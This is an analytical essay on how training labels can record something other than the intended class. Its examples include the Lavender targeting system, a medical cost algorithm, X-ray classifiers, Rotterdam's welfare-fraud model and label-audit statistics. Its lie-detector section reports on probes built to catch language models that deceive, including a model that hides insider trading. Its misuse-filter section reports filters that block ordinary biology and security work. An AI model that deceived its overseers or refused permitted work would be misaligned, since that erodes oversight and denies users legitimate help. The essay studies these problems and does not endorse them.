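Affiliation with Hamas is a broader concept than membership in its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza, so many police officers, clerks and ministry employees were affiliated with it in some sense. Suppose the sample contained 400 people and the staff found that 360 were affiliated. If a quarter of the 360 worked only for the civilian government, 270 of the 400, or 67.5%, belonged to the military wing. If none did, the figure would be 90%. +972 Magazine uses both definitions, elsewhere describing the other 10% as people who were not in the military wing at all. Perhaps the staff did check for military membership and a source summarized their work loosely. Without the staff's written criteria, the 90% is at most an upper limit on precision for fighters, and only for people selected at the threshold in use that day.

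One officer asked how close a person must be to Hamas to count as affiliated. He mentioned people who help the group without being paid and people who have left it. B. defended the system, saying it had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept some errors.

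### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. On a page first published in June 2024 and last updated on October 19, 2026, the IDF (2024) calls it "completely false" that Lavender autonomously selects targets or that the military uses it unlawfully. It describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that helps analysts combine information they already hold from several sources. It says the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack, and that a person's inclusion can never be the sole basis for identifying them as a target. The IDF says an analyst must examine the intelligence, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. In a separate reply to The Guardian, the IDF goes further, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies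 terrorist operatives" or one that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

If that description is complete, Lavender has no training labels and no classifier whose target they could have changed. Someone would still have to decide who counts as an operative when choosing whom to put in the database and what to record about them. The entry rule could be loose even without machine learning, as it can be for a police list of gang members. The IDF says it regularly updates the database and verifies the data, but it gives no error rate or entry criteria.

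According to the page, the target concept should follow the military's procedures, under which a person is a lawful target if they belong to an organized armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or take a direct part in hostilities. By that standard, a rescue worker who does neither is a false positive. The dispute with the anonymous officers is about whether the military followed this definition when it trained and used Lavender.

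Human Rights Watch found evidence that at least one Israeli system made predictions. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch concluded from the presentation that the tool used positive-unlabeled learning, and believes it was either Lavender or built on the same technology. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides of a 2023 lecture by a commander at the unit and reports that he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

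The lecture is stronger evidence than the anonymous testimony on this point, because a serving officer gave it before the controversy began. It is hard to reconcile with the military's reply to The Guardian, unless the military had stopped using the tool or considers it separate from Lavender. The officer did not say who was in the training data. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organizations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warns that if similarly broad definitions were used in training, a system could select civilians.

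Technical descriptions of Lavender also differ. The Lieber Institute article that relayed the accounts of a loosened definition describes the method as supervised learning on labeled data sets, not positive-unlabeled learning. The difference would matter for estimating how many people the system missed or wrongly flagged, because only positive-unlabeled learning treats unlabeled residents as stand-in negatives. It matters less for the effect of including civil defense workers among the positives, since that would skew either kind of classifier.

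In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Noah Sylvia writes that outsiders cannot fully judge the disputed claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. He adds that even a tool that only sorts intelligence would affect which people analysts examine, so analysts would need to know how reliable its correlations are. He thinks the large number of targets the military struck makes it less plausible that people thoroughly analyzed each one.

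### Evidence since 2024

The most specific later example of a labeling error comes from an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025). An Israeli intelligence officer said the military's targeting system had identified a list of high school students as potential fighters. The list was an Excel spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic and attached to several people's files, with the names of at least 1,000 students taking an exam in one area of Gaza. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence in those files and that he caught the mistake. He worried that other officers, some of them younger than 20 and under pressure to find targets quickly, would miss such errors.

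This is one officer's account, and he did not say that the list had entered any training data or that the system involved was Lavender. But it shows how a single misread document can lead to hundreds of people with the same features being wrongly labeled as positives. The students were about the same age, lived in the same area and presumably knew each other. If anyone had used the list as training examples, a classifier could easily have learned to recognize teenagers from those schools. The military told the AP that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy".

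Several publications in 2026 repeat the claim about loose definitions without adding evidence for it. *From Democracies to Autocracies (2026)* lists "loose definitions" of a military target among the features that expanded Lavender's reach, along with its integration with other military systems and a 10% error rate. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe a system that learns from a few confirmed militants and scores everyone else by similarity to them. Woodcock says the score expresses "membership in or closeness to" armed groups. If that is accurate, the score combines two concepts, because a militant's mother is close to an armed group without belonging to it. But Woodcock, a legal scholar, and Rehak, a computer scientist, rely on published reporting and have not had access to the system.

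The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in September 2026, presents new testimony. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, explain that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers, and concealed their identities. They had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 are not independent confirmation of the first six witnesses. They describe the film as being about orders, policies and patterns of operation, and argue that the killing of civilians was intentional. If they are right, better training labels would have done little to prevent it.

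Ben Daniel's openly polemical essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) also argues that error was not the main danger, and it describes why officers might have wanted a broad definition. Two days into the war, according to the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000. These included buildings and other sites as well as people, so the increase does not measure Lavender's output.

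### Loose labels or a low threshold?

The officers' accounts suggest two ways civil defense workers could have ended up on Lavender's lists. The training labels may have led the program to give them high scores. Or the program may have correctly ranked them below fighters, but the army may have set the threshold low enough to include them.

A small share of wrong labels could be enough for the first explanation to hold, as in the two-profile example. Suppose that Gaza had 30,000 fighters and 3,000 civil defense workers, and that the training set's 1,000 positives were 900 fighters and 100 civil defense workers. If the program could tell the two groups apart by their phone use, 3% of people with a fighter's profile would be labeled positive (900 of 30,000), against 3.3% of those with a civil defense profile (100 of 3,000). Civil defense workers would then rank slightly above fighters, even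 though only 10% of the positive labels were wrong. If the same 100 wrong labels were spread over 30,000 government employees with similar phone use, only 0.3% of that group would be labeled positive, and fighters would rank well above them. The real sizes of these groups in the training data are unknown.

B.'s testimony gives some support to the second explanation. He said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar". Lowering the threshold adds people the system scored as less likely to be militants. Since civil defense workers deal with the Hamas government, some would probably be marked as the threshold fell, even if every training label had been correct.

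But B. also said that the army at times defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and that Lavender then began to flag many police officers and civil defense workers. The army may have lowered the threshold, trained Lavender on a new set of labels, or both. Only new labels would change how Lavender ranked people, and raising the threshold again would not undo that change, because the civil defense workers would still rank near the top.

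The evidence for redirection is therefore more direct for Lavender than for SKYNET, but less well documented. Someone who worked with the training team described the wrong labels and predicted their effect, and other officers reported seeing the kind of flags that person predicted. No one has published the scores that would distinguish between the two explanations. To get them, the military would have to retrain the system without the civil defense workers and government employees and check whether other people in those jobs fell in the ranking.

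## Which other classifiers learned the labeling rule instead of the intended class?

Researchers and journalists have had better access to classifiers in medicine, welfare and AI safety than to Lavender, so they could compare the class each one identified with the class its builders intended. Most of the labels in these cases accurately recorded something other than the target concept.

### Medical cost as a label for medical need

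Many US health systems run programs that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so health systems use software to rank patients. The target concept is high medical need, but the developers of one widely used commercial tool trained it to predict a patient's future medical costs.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that the tool was less likely to select Black patients than equally sick white patients. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* attributes this to unequal access to care: white patients were more likely to seek treatment, so they ran up higher bills than equally sick Black patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, a 2025 follow-up, reports that the tool predicted costs equally well for both groups, so testing it against its own label would not have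 exposed the problem.

Even a perfect forecast of cost can rank patients by need in the wrong order. Suppose a patient needs $10,000 of care a year but gets only $7,000 worth because of poor insurance. That patient would rank below a healthier person who needs $8,000 of care and gets all of it.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the tool selected for extra help. Obermeyer's team calculated that their share would be 46.5% if the tool treated equally sick Black and white patients alike. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* attributes this increase to replacing the cost label, but the increase measures the disparity in the tool's selections, not the effect of a new label. The team tested new labels separately by training models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the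 number of active chronic conditions. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses on record.

The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, and Obermeyer's team cautioned that the findings might not apply elsewhere. The team later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. The 2025 follow-up used the same case to test a method for choosing between labels before training a full model. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, with equal numbers of Black and white patients. It concluded that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

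### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. The condition can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

ChestX-ray14 is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. According to *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), its creators extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and did not verify them image by image. An X-ray taken to check on a chest drain can therefore carry the same "pneumothorax" label as one that revealed a newly collapsed lung.

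In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network that others had trained on this collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain and measured the network's performance on each group. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

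| Collapsed lungs in the test set | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | not given |

About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall AUC mostly reflects patients whom doctors had already treated. A hospital using the software to catch unnoticed collapsed lungs would get much worse results than that AUC suggests.

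These results alone do not prove that the network relied on drains, because doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are also easier to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides stronger evidence. Classifiers trained to detect a collapsed lung were more confident when a drain was present, in two collections of X-rays and for both sexes. This was true even of images labeled as having no collapsed lung, where the size of the collapse can't explain the difference.

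Whether the labels were wrong depends on the target concept. If the target is any collapsed lung, an image of a treated patient is a correct positive as long as the lung is still partly collapsed. If the target is a collapsed lung that needs attention, about 80% of the positives in the test set were contamination. Those images shared a conspicuous feature, so the contamination was feature-dependent.

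Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also describe a collection of shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, labeled "normal" or "abnormal", in which some labels were wrong by any definition. A radiologist reviewed the images and found that 92% of those with fractures were labeled "abnormal", but only 60% of those with degenerative joint disease were. The team suspects that radiologists often leave minor findings out of their reports. A network trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative disease. The missing labels may explain only part of this difference, because degenerative disease is also harder to see than a fracture.

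Researchers still use ChestX-ray14, but some now check their results on other images. The 2026 study that described ChestX-ray14's labels repeated its main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung. The outlines confirm that a collapse is present, but they don't show which patients had been treated. Routine checks by patient group can also miss this kind of problem. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that such checks work only for recorded characteristics.

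### Welfare fraud in Rotterdam

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a classifier to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The classifier, which the city built with the consulting firm Accenture, calculated a risk score from 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some had to hand over bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others.

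Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the trained model and its code and published its findings with Wired in 2023. The city had refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in a file of charts. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the training data covered only people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud" according to the outcome.

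The target concept was welfare fraud, but the label also covered unintentional failures to report. The city told the journalists that recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, and that the system was meant to find unreported changes quickly. Someone who forgot to mention a new roommate could therefore count as a positive.

About half the people in the training data had a positive label, compared with about 21% of recipients whom the city had investigated at random. The city had chosen many of the people in the data in other ways, such as through anonymous tips or "theme investigations" of particular groups, like all young men on welfare in one neighborhood. People picked by the model also went into the data used to retrain it each year. If the extra positives had been a random sample of all offenders, the scores would have been too high but in the right order.

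The classifier therefore estimated how likely people with given features were to have a positive label *if the city had investigated them*:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, investigated),

which can differ from P(Y = 1 | X = x), the share among all recipients with those features. Braun and colleagues describe how this could make one sex look more suspicious than the other. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose that men and women cheat equally often, that 60% of tips lead to a finding of fraud, and that only 20% of theme investigations do. If 80 of 100 investigated women came from tips and 20 from theme investigations, 52 of them would be labeled positive. If the proportions were reversed for men, only 28 of 100 would be. Every label could be correct, and the classifier would still learn that women are nearly twice as likely to commit fraud.

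The training data also included only 52 people under 27, while a representative file of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age was by far the most important factor in the score, and younger people scored higher.

To see what else raised the score, the journalists copied the training data, changed one characteristic for everyone in the copy, and ran the model again. When they gave everyone poor Dutch skills, the model flagged about 2.2 times as many people as when they gave everyone good ones. It flagged more than five times as many when they gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother as when they used that of a single Dutch man.

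These tests show what the model responded to, but not whether those responses were wrong. Braun and colleagues did not have the individual fraud labels, so they couldn't check whether the groups with higher scores committed more fraud. They also did not know which people the city had investigated at random, whose cases would have given the fairest test.

Even by the city's own evaluation, the model was not very accurate, finding fraud only 50% more often than random selection. If random selection finds fraud in 21% of cases, the model would find it in about 32%, so roughly two out of three people it flagged would not have committed fraud. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

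Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's list of variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. According to a version of the Wired story published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, and that some of its data could bias the results. In 2023 the city said it was designing a more transparent replacement but declined to share details.

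### Lie detectors trained on instructed lies

Some AI safety researchers want to detect when a language model is deceiving people. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Training a probe requires labeled examples of deception, but well-documented cases of models deceiving people on their own are rare. Researchers therefore often tell a model to be honest in some examples and dishonest in others, and use the instruction as the label.

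*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained this way reach AUCs above 0.96 on several tests, including one in which a model acting as a stock trader hides its use of inside information. But these probes also often flag fiction and role-play, which suggests they may detect something broader than deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that many of the usual examples of deception may not contain any. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions, like an actor. In one test, a model plays a Secret Service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, which counts as dishonest in this test, but it also described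 its character's posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story.

In another example, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often chose a wrong letter, which an early version of the data set would have labeled as deception. But Gemma then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse while following the one-letter instruction, since a model trying to fool the user would not have admitted it.

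Smith and colleagues considered other sources of labels and found problems with each. For instance, if researchers labeled deception using the reasoning that many models write out before answering, a detector tested on those examples might recognize only deception that a model puts into words. Smith and colleagues claim only that there are too few reliable examples to tell whether existing detectors fail on strategic deception.

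The instruction and the behavior can also differ. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calculates how often the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied". If half the examples have each instruction, and the model lies at rate d₁ when told to be honest and d₂ when told to deceive, the two labels agree in a share of cases equal to

½ × [(1 − d₁) + d₂].

If a model lied 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 80% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels would match whether it lied in 87.5% of examples. Contamination would be 20%, the share of examples labeled deceptive that contain no lie. If the model always obeyed, the labels would match perfectly and contamination would be zero, at least for the target "lied". But it would then be impossible to tell from the training data whether the probe had learned to detect lies or instructions to lie.

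Jayabahu demonstrated a similar ambiguity with a game in which a model is given a secret, either 0 or 1, and should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. A probe trained to read the secret from conversations with allies could learn either the true value or the answer the model was supposed to give, because the two were always the same. In conversations with rivals, where the two were opposites, the probe was almost always backward, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement. Because the secret was written in the prompt, the probe may have been reading a stored copy of it rather than something the model had worked out.

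von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing kinds of probe on 8,916 answers from three language models. Half the answers were true and came from the model's normal assistant persona. The other half were false and came from the same model playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A probe could do well on this test by recognizing the instruction to play a character, so they ran it again with both answers placed after that instruction. In a separate test, they asked a simple question, such as a sum, and told the model to put its answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer was in the right ones. These are some of the AUCs for the model Llama 3.3 70B.

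| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | True answer disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Trained on replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on true and false replies to one instruction | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the existing probes fell below chance once the instruction no longer revealed the answer. The third still worked, probably because its training data paired both true and false replies with the same instruction. But in the brackets test, it nearly always rated the wrong answer as more truthful. All but one of the existing probes had this problem, and the exception gave backward results on other tests. The probes had apparently learned to treat obeying the instruction as a sign of truth, since the two usually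 occur together in the training data.

To train the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, and labeled each answer by whether it was true. This separated truth from obedience, but they designed the added examples to counter the same confusions that the tests measure, and they expect that other confusions remain. With another language model, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their tests for specific confusions, including the one with brackets, but its AUC was only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same instruction.

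The two teams also disagree about the target concept. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement made in character as a lie, because it can mislead a user whatever the reason. The same statement may not be deception under Smith and colleagues' definition. A probe that ignored all role-play would miss many positives under the first definition but might be working correctly under the second.

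Spontaneous lies, which the model was not instructed to tell, are the closest available test of a lie detector's intended use. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) evaluated a detector on a mixture of instructed and spontaneous lies, and found AUCs of 0.94 for a smaller language model and 0.98 for a larger one. But at the cut-off used in the paper, the detector flagged only 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger one's. The paper cautions that these lies were subtle, so the result is not strong evidence that the detector is broken. It does show that a high score on a test made up largely of instructed lies is little evidence of how well a detector catches spontaneous ones.

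### Misuse filters that block harmless questions

AI companies also use classifiers to stop people from using their systems to cause harm. These classifiers are meant to detect requests that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, but many such requests look just like ordinary scientific or security work.

Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all questions about biology and sent them to a less capable model. The filter was closer to a detector of biology in general than of dangerous biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic chose this deliberately, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

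A small outside test shows how broad the filter was. The website seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test to Fable 5, and the filter blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on high-school mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to establish that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but it plainly did not separate the two.

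In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the filter should block, listing harmless uses in more detail. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the filter. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The improvement came from changing the definition, not from correcting labels that misapplied the old one. The count includes requests that Anthropic still wants to block, so the 85% is not a reduction in the false positive rate. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement does not include a figure for how many it misses. Fable 5 continued to block professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

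Anthropic's security filter shows how much a false positive rate depends on the labeling rule. According to the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026), the filter lets users look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. Anthropic acknowledges that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons, but the filter is meant to block them too. Because the card defines false positives as uses that the filter "is not intended to block", blocking these people doesn't count as a false positive.

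The text of a request often doesn't show whether its use is harmful or legitimate. Anthropic says of Fable 5's security filter that professional security testing differs from a real attack mainly in who is doing it and with what authorization, so the filter blocks both. The company also blocks a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests to avoid missing dangerous ones. More accurate labels would not help the filter separate hired testers from criminals, because both would still send the same words. According to its support pages, Anthropic is adding information about how far it can trust an account, and it lets vetted users apply for less restricted access.

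Figures for how often the filters step in are easy to mistake for error rates. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 switched to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes justified switches. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filter. A blog post by Kelly quotes that figure but also describes it as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's filter produces fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still triggers more often than the filter on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

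### Wrong labels and correct labels of the wrong thing

One way to distinguish labeling errors from mismatches between the labeling rule and the target concept is to recheck the records carefully, using the rule as written. If the recheck would change the label, the label is wrong. If the label would stay the same but the case falls outside the target concept, the label follows the rule correctly, but the rule doesn't match the concept.

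| Classifier | Intended class | What a positive label recorded | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management tool | Patients with high medical need | High medical costs | Correct label of the wrong thing |
| X-ray classifier | Collapsed lungs that need attention | A collapsed lung in the radiologist's report | Mostly a correct label of the wrong thing, with some wrong labels possible |
| Rotterdam's model | Welfare recipients who cheat | An irregularity found by investigators | Broad label and a skewed sample of people |
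| Lie detectors | Models that deceive on their own | An instruction to be dishonest | Correct label of the wrong thing, but wrong if read as "lied" when the model disobeyed |
| Misuse filters | Requests that would help cause harm | Requests covered by the company's rules | Deliberately broad label |

Checking records more carefully would have done little to improve the care management tool, since the bills were accurate. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure. The tool needed a different label, and so does the X-ray classifier if its purpose is to find untreated patients, because even a perfect reading of every report would mark people with drains as positive.

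Even if Rotterdam's investigators had correctly identified every deliberate cheat among the people they checked, the training data would still have overrepresented people who attracted tips or belonged to a group the city had decided to investigate. To avoid this, the city needed labels for people chosen at random. It had some, but it mixed them with the rest.

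## What can an audit of the labels detect?

A label audit rechecks a sample of labels against better evidence or a written definition. A few hundred cases are enough to estimate the overall share of wrong labels fairly precisely. Finding the errors that would change what a classifier learns to target is harder, because they may look correct to the auditors or belong to a group too small to affect that share much.

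### Designing the check

To measure contamination, auditors should draw cases at random from those labeled positive. If they choose the people with the fullest files, they will probably pick the best-supported labels. They should also hide the original label from reviewers, since a reviewer who knows that an officer listed a man as a gang member may read doubtful evidence as confirmation. Reviewers can guess the label if every case was labeled positive, so auditors need to mix in some cases labeled negative.

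An audit should check labels against evidence that the labeling rule did not use. If another patient's penicillin allergy was entered on a chart, a second clerk who reads that chart will confirm the entry, but a test dose can contradict it. Automated checks can fail in the same way. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors in tests of AI systems where the reference answers contained a mistake and the procedure that checked them by replaying them had the same mistake.

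Two reviewers should judge each case independently, and a third should settle disagreements. Frequent disagreement suggests that the definition is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reviewers are right, because both may have misread the definition in the same way.

An audit's procedure can change its result considerably. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares two relabelings of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers. In the first, people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. In the second, they labeled every noticeable object from scratch. The first relabeling implies that 15.7% of the original labels are wrong, and the second 11.1%. The two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

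### From a sample to a range

Suppose auditors check 300 labels and find that 270 are right. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's share typically falls from the true one, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction from 90%, so it runs from about 87% to 93%. The size of the whole file hardly affects the width, so a sample of 300 labels gives about the same precision for a file of five million as for one of 10,000. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels.

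This formula fails if the auditors find no errors, because the standard error comes out as zero. If a share p of all labels is wrong, the chance of drawing n labels without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend using 3/n as the upper limit for surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. An audit that finds no errors in 300 labels is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%.

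Both calculations account only for sampling error. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) compares a sample with a full count. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, invoice and résumé. An earlier study by the same team checked 16,000 of its training pages and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong, with a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points. Seven students then spent roughly two years reviewing the whole collection. The comparable figure for the training pages was 9.0%, which is outside the range expected from sampling error. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review an entire category see more borderline pages and notice patterns that a sample does not reveal.

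### Agreement with which definition?

Auditors who use the same loose definition as the labelers will confirm the wrong labels it produced. Suppose all 30 wrong labels in the two-profile example belong to people in profile B, where members are rare. Auditors who use the strict definition would count all 30 as errors, but auditors who count everyone in B as a member would confirm them all.

| What the auditors check | Correct, strict definition | Correct, loose definition |
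|---|---|---|
| The 100 positive labels | 70 | 100 |
| The 500 people in profile B, whom the faulty classifier flags | 10 | 500 |
| 500 people from profile A, whom a better classifier flags | 200 | 200 |

The second team could use the rule of three to report that at most about 3% of the labels are wrong. It would also prefer the faulty classifier, by 500 to 200. Larger samples and more reviewers would only make the team more confident. The same problem affects the 90% accuracy reported for Lavender.

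RVL-CDIP's creators never published definitions of its categories, so Larson and Leach wrote their own, based on what each category already contained. Scanned checks, for example, made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages in an early review, so the auditors ruled that checks belong in "budget". If those shares hold for the whole collection, the opposite ruling would have raised the error rate of the same labels from 17% to about 26% for "budget" and lowered it from 15% to about 11% for "invoice".

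Disputes over how to interpret a label can outnumber plain mistakes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which presents a detector of misbehavior by AI systems, audits 24 test datasets and gives verdicts on individual items for 21 of them. The most common verdict was a defect of interpretation in nine of those 21, a dispute over the boundary of the concept in six, and a definite defect in the rule or the label definition in only two. In one test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the label recorded whether the answer was correct. The language model under test answered 44 of 50 questions wrongly even when the user had expressed no opinion, so most of the answers labeled sycophantic were ordinary mistakes.

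Auditing the same sample under both definitions can expose this problem. Someone who knows what the classifier is for should write the strict definition before seeing any cases and name the groups it excludes. In the two-profile example, the results would differ by 30 points, and all the disputed labels would belong to people in profile B.

### Errors concentrated in a small group

The overall error rate can be low even when nearly every label in a small group is wrong. For example, if 300 of 10,000 positive labels come from one group, and 95% of those labels and 1% of the others are wrong, then 382 labels are wrong in total, or 3.8%. A random sample of 300 labels would include about nine from the group, and auditors who reported only the overall result would say that about 96% of the labels are right.

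Yet a classifier could still rank the mislabeled group first if few other people share its profile, as in the two-profile example.

Checking a separate sample from each group avoids this. A sample of 30 labels from the small group would include about 28 wrong ones. To calculate the overall error rate, the auditors weight each group's rate by that group's share of all the labels. The rule of three applies within subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. When auditors find no errors in a group, the limit they can put on its error rate therefore depends on how many of that group's labels they checked. If an audit of 300 labels finds no errors but includes only 50 labels from one group, that group's error rate could still be as high as 6%.

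In RVL-CDIP, 10.5% of labels are wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Larson and Leach could assign 3,878 of the mislabeled letters to another category, and 84% of those were memos.

Auditors who don't know which groups to separate can start with the errors they find. Suppose a random sample contains 30 wrong labels, and 2% of outsiders work for the civilian government. If the contamination were random, auditors would expect fewer than one of those 30 people to have such a job. The chance of finding five or more would be less than one in 1,000, so if auditors found five, the contamination would almost certainly be feature-dependent.

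Auditors can also use the classifier's scores to find wrong labels. In the two-profile example, people in B score highest, so checking the 30 labeled people with the highest scores would find about 29 wrong labels, compared with about nine in a random 30. Auditors need the strict definition for this check, but they don't need to know in advance that profile B exists.

Searching among the cases that classifiers get wrong finds a different set of errors. Guo ran 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet photographs and kept the 1,892 for which none of them predicted the recorded label. According to the relabeling from scratch, 61% of those labels were wrong, against 11.1% overall. Checking these photographs is therefore an efficient way to find wrong labels, but they contain only about a fifth of the total. For every other wrong label, at least one classifier had predicted the same wrong class.

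### Using a classifier to find wrong labels

The best-known automated method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from earlier techniques. It has four steps.

1. Divide the data into parts, train a classifier on all but one part, and have it predict class probabilities for the part left out. Repeat this until every example has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it.
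2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probabilities that the classifier gave the class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Compare each example's probabilities with the thresholds. If it reaches the threshold for another class but not for its own, count it as a suspected error. If it reaches several, use the class with the highest probability.
4. Scale the counts to match the number of examples with each label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong, and reviewers can check or remove the most suspicious ones.

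Suppose photographs labeled "dog" receive an average probability of 0.8 for "dog", and those labeled "coyote" an average of 0.6 for "coyote". A photograph labeled "dog" that gets 0.3 for "dog" and 0.65 for "coyote" is then a suspected coyote.

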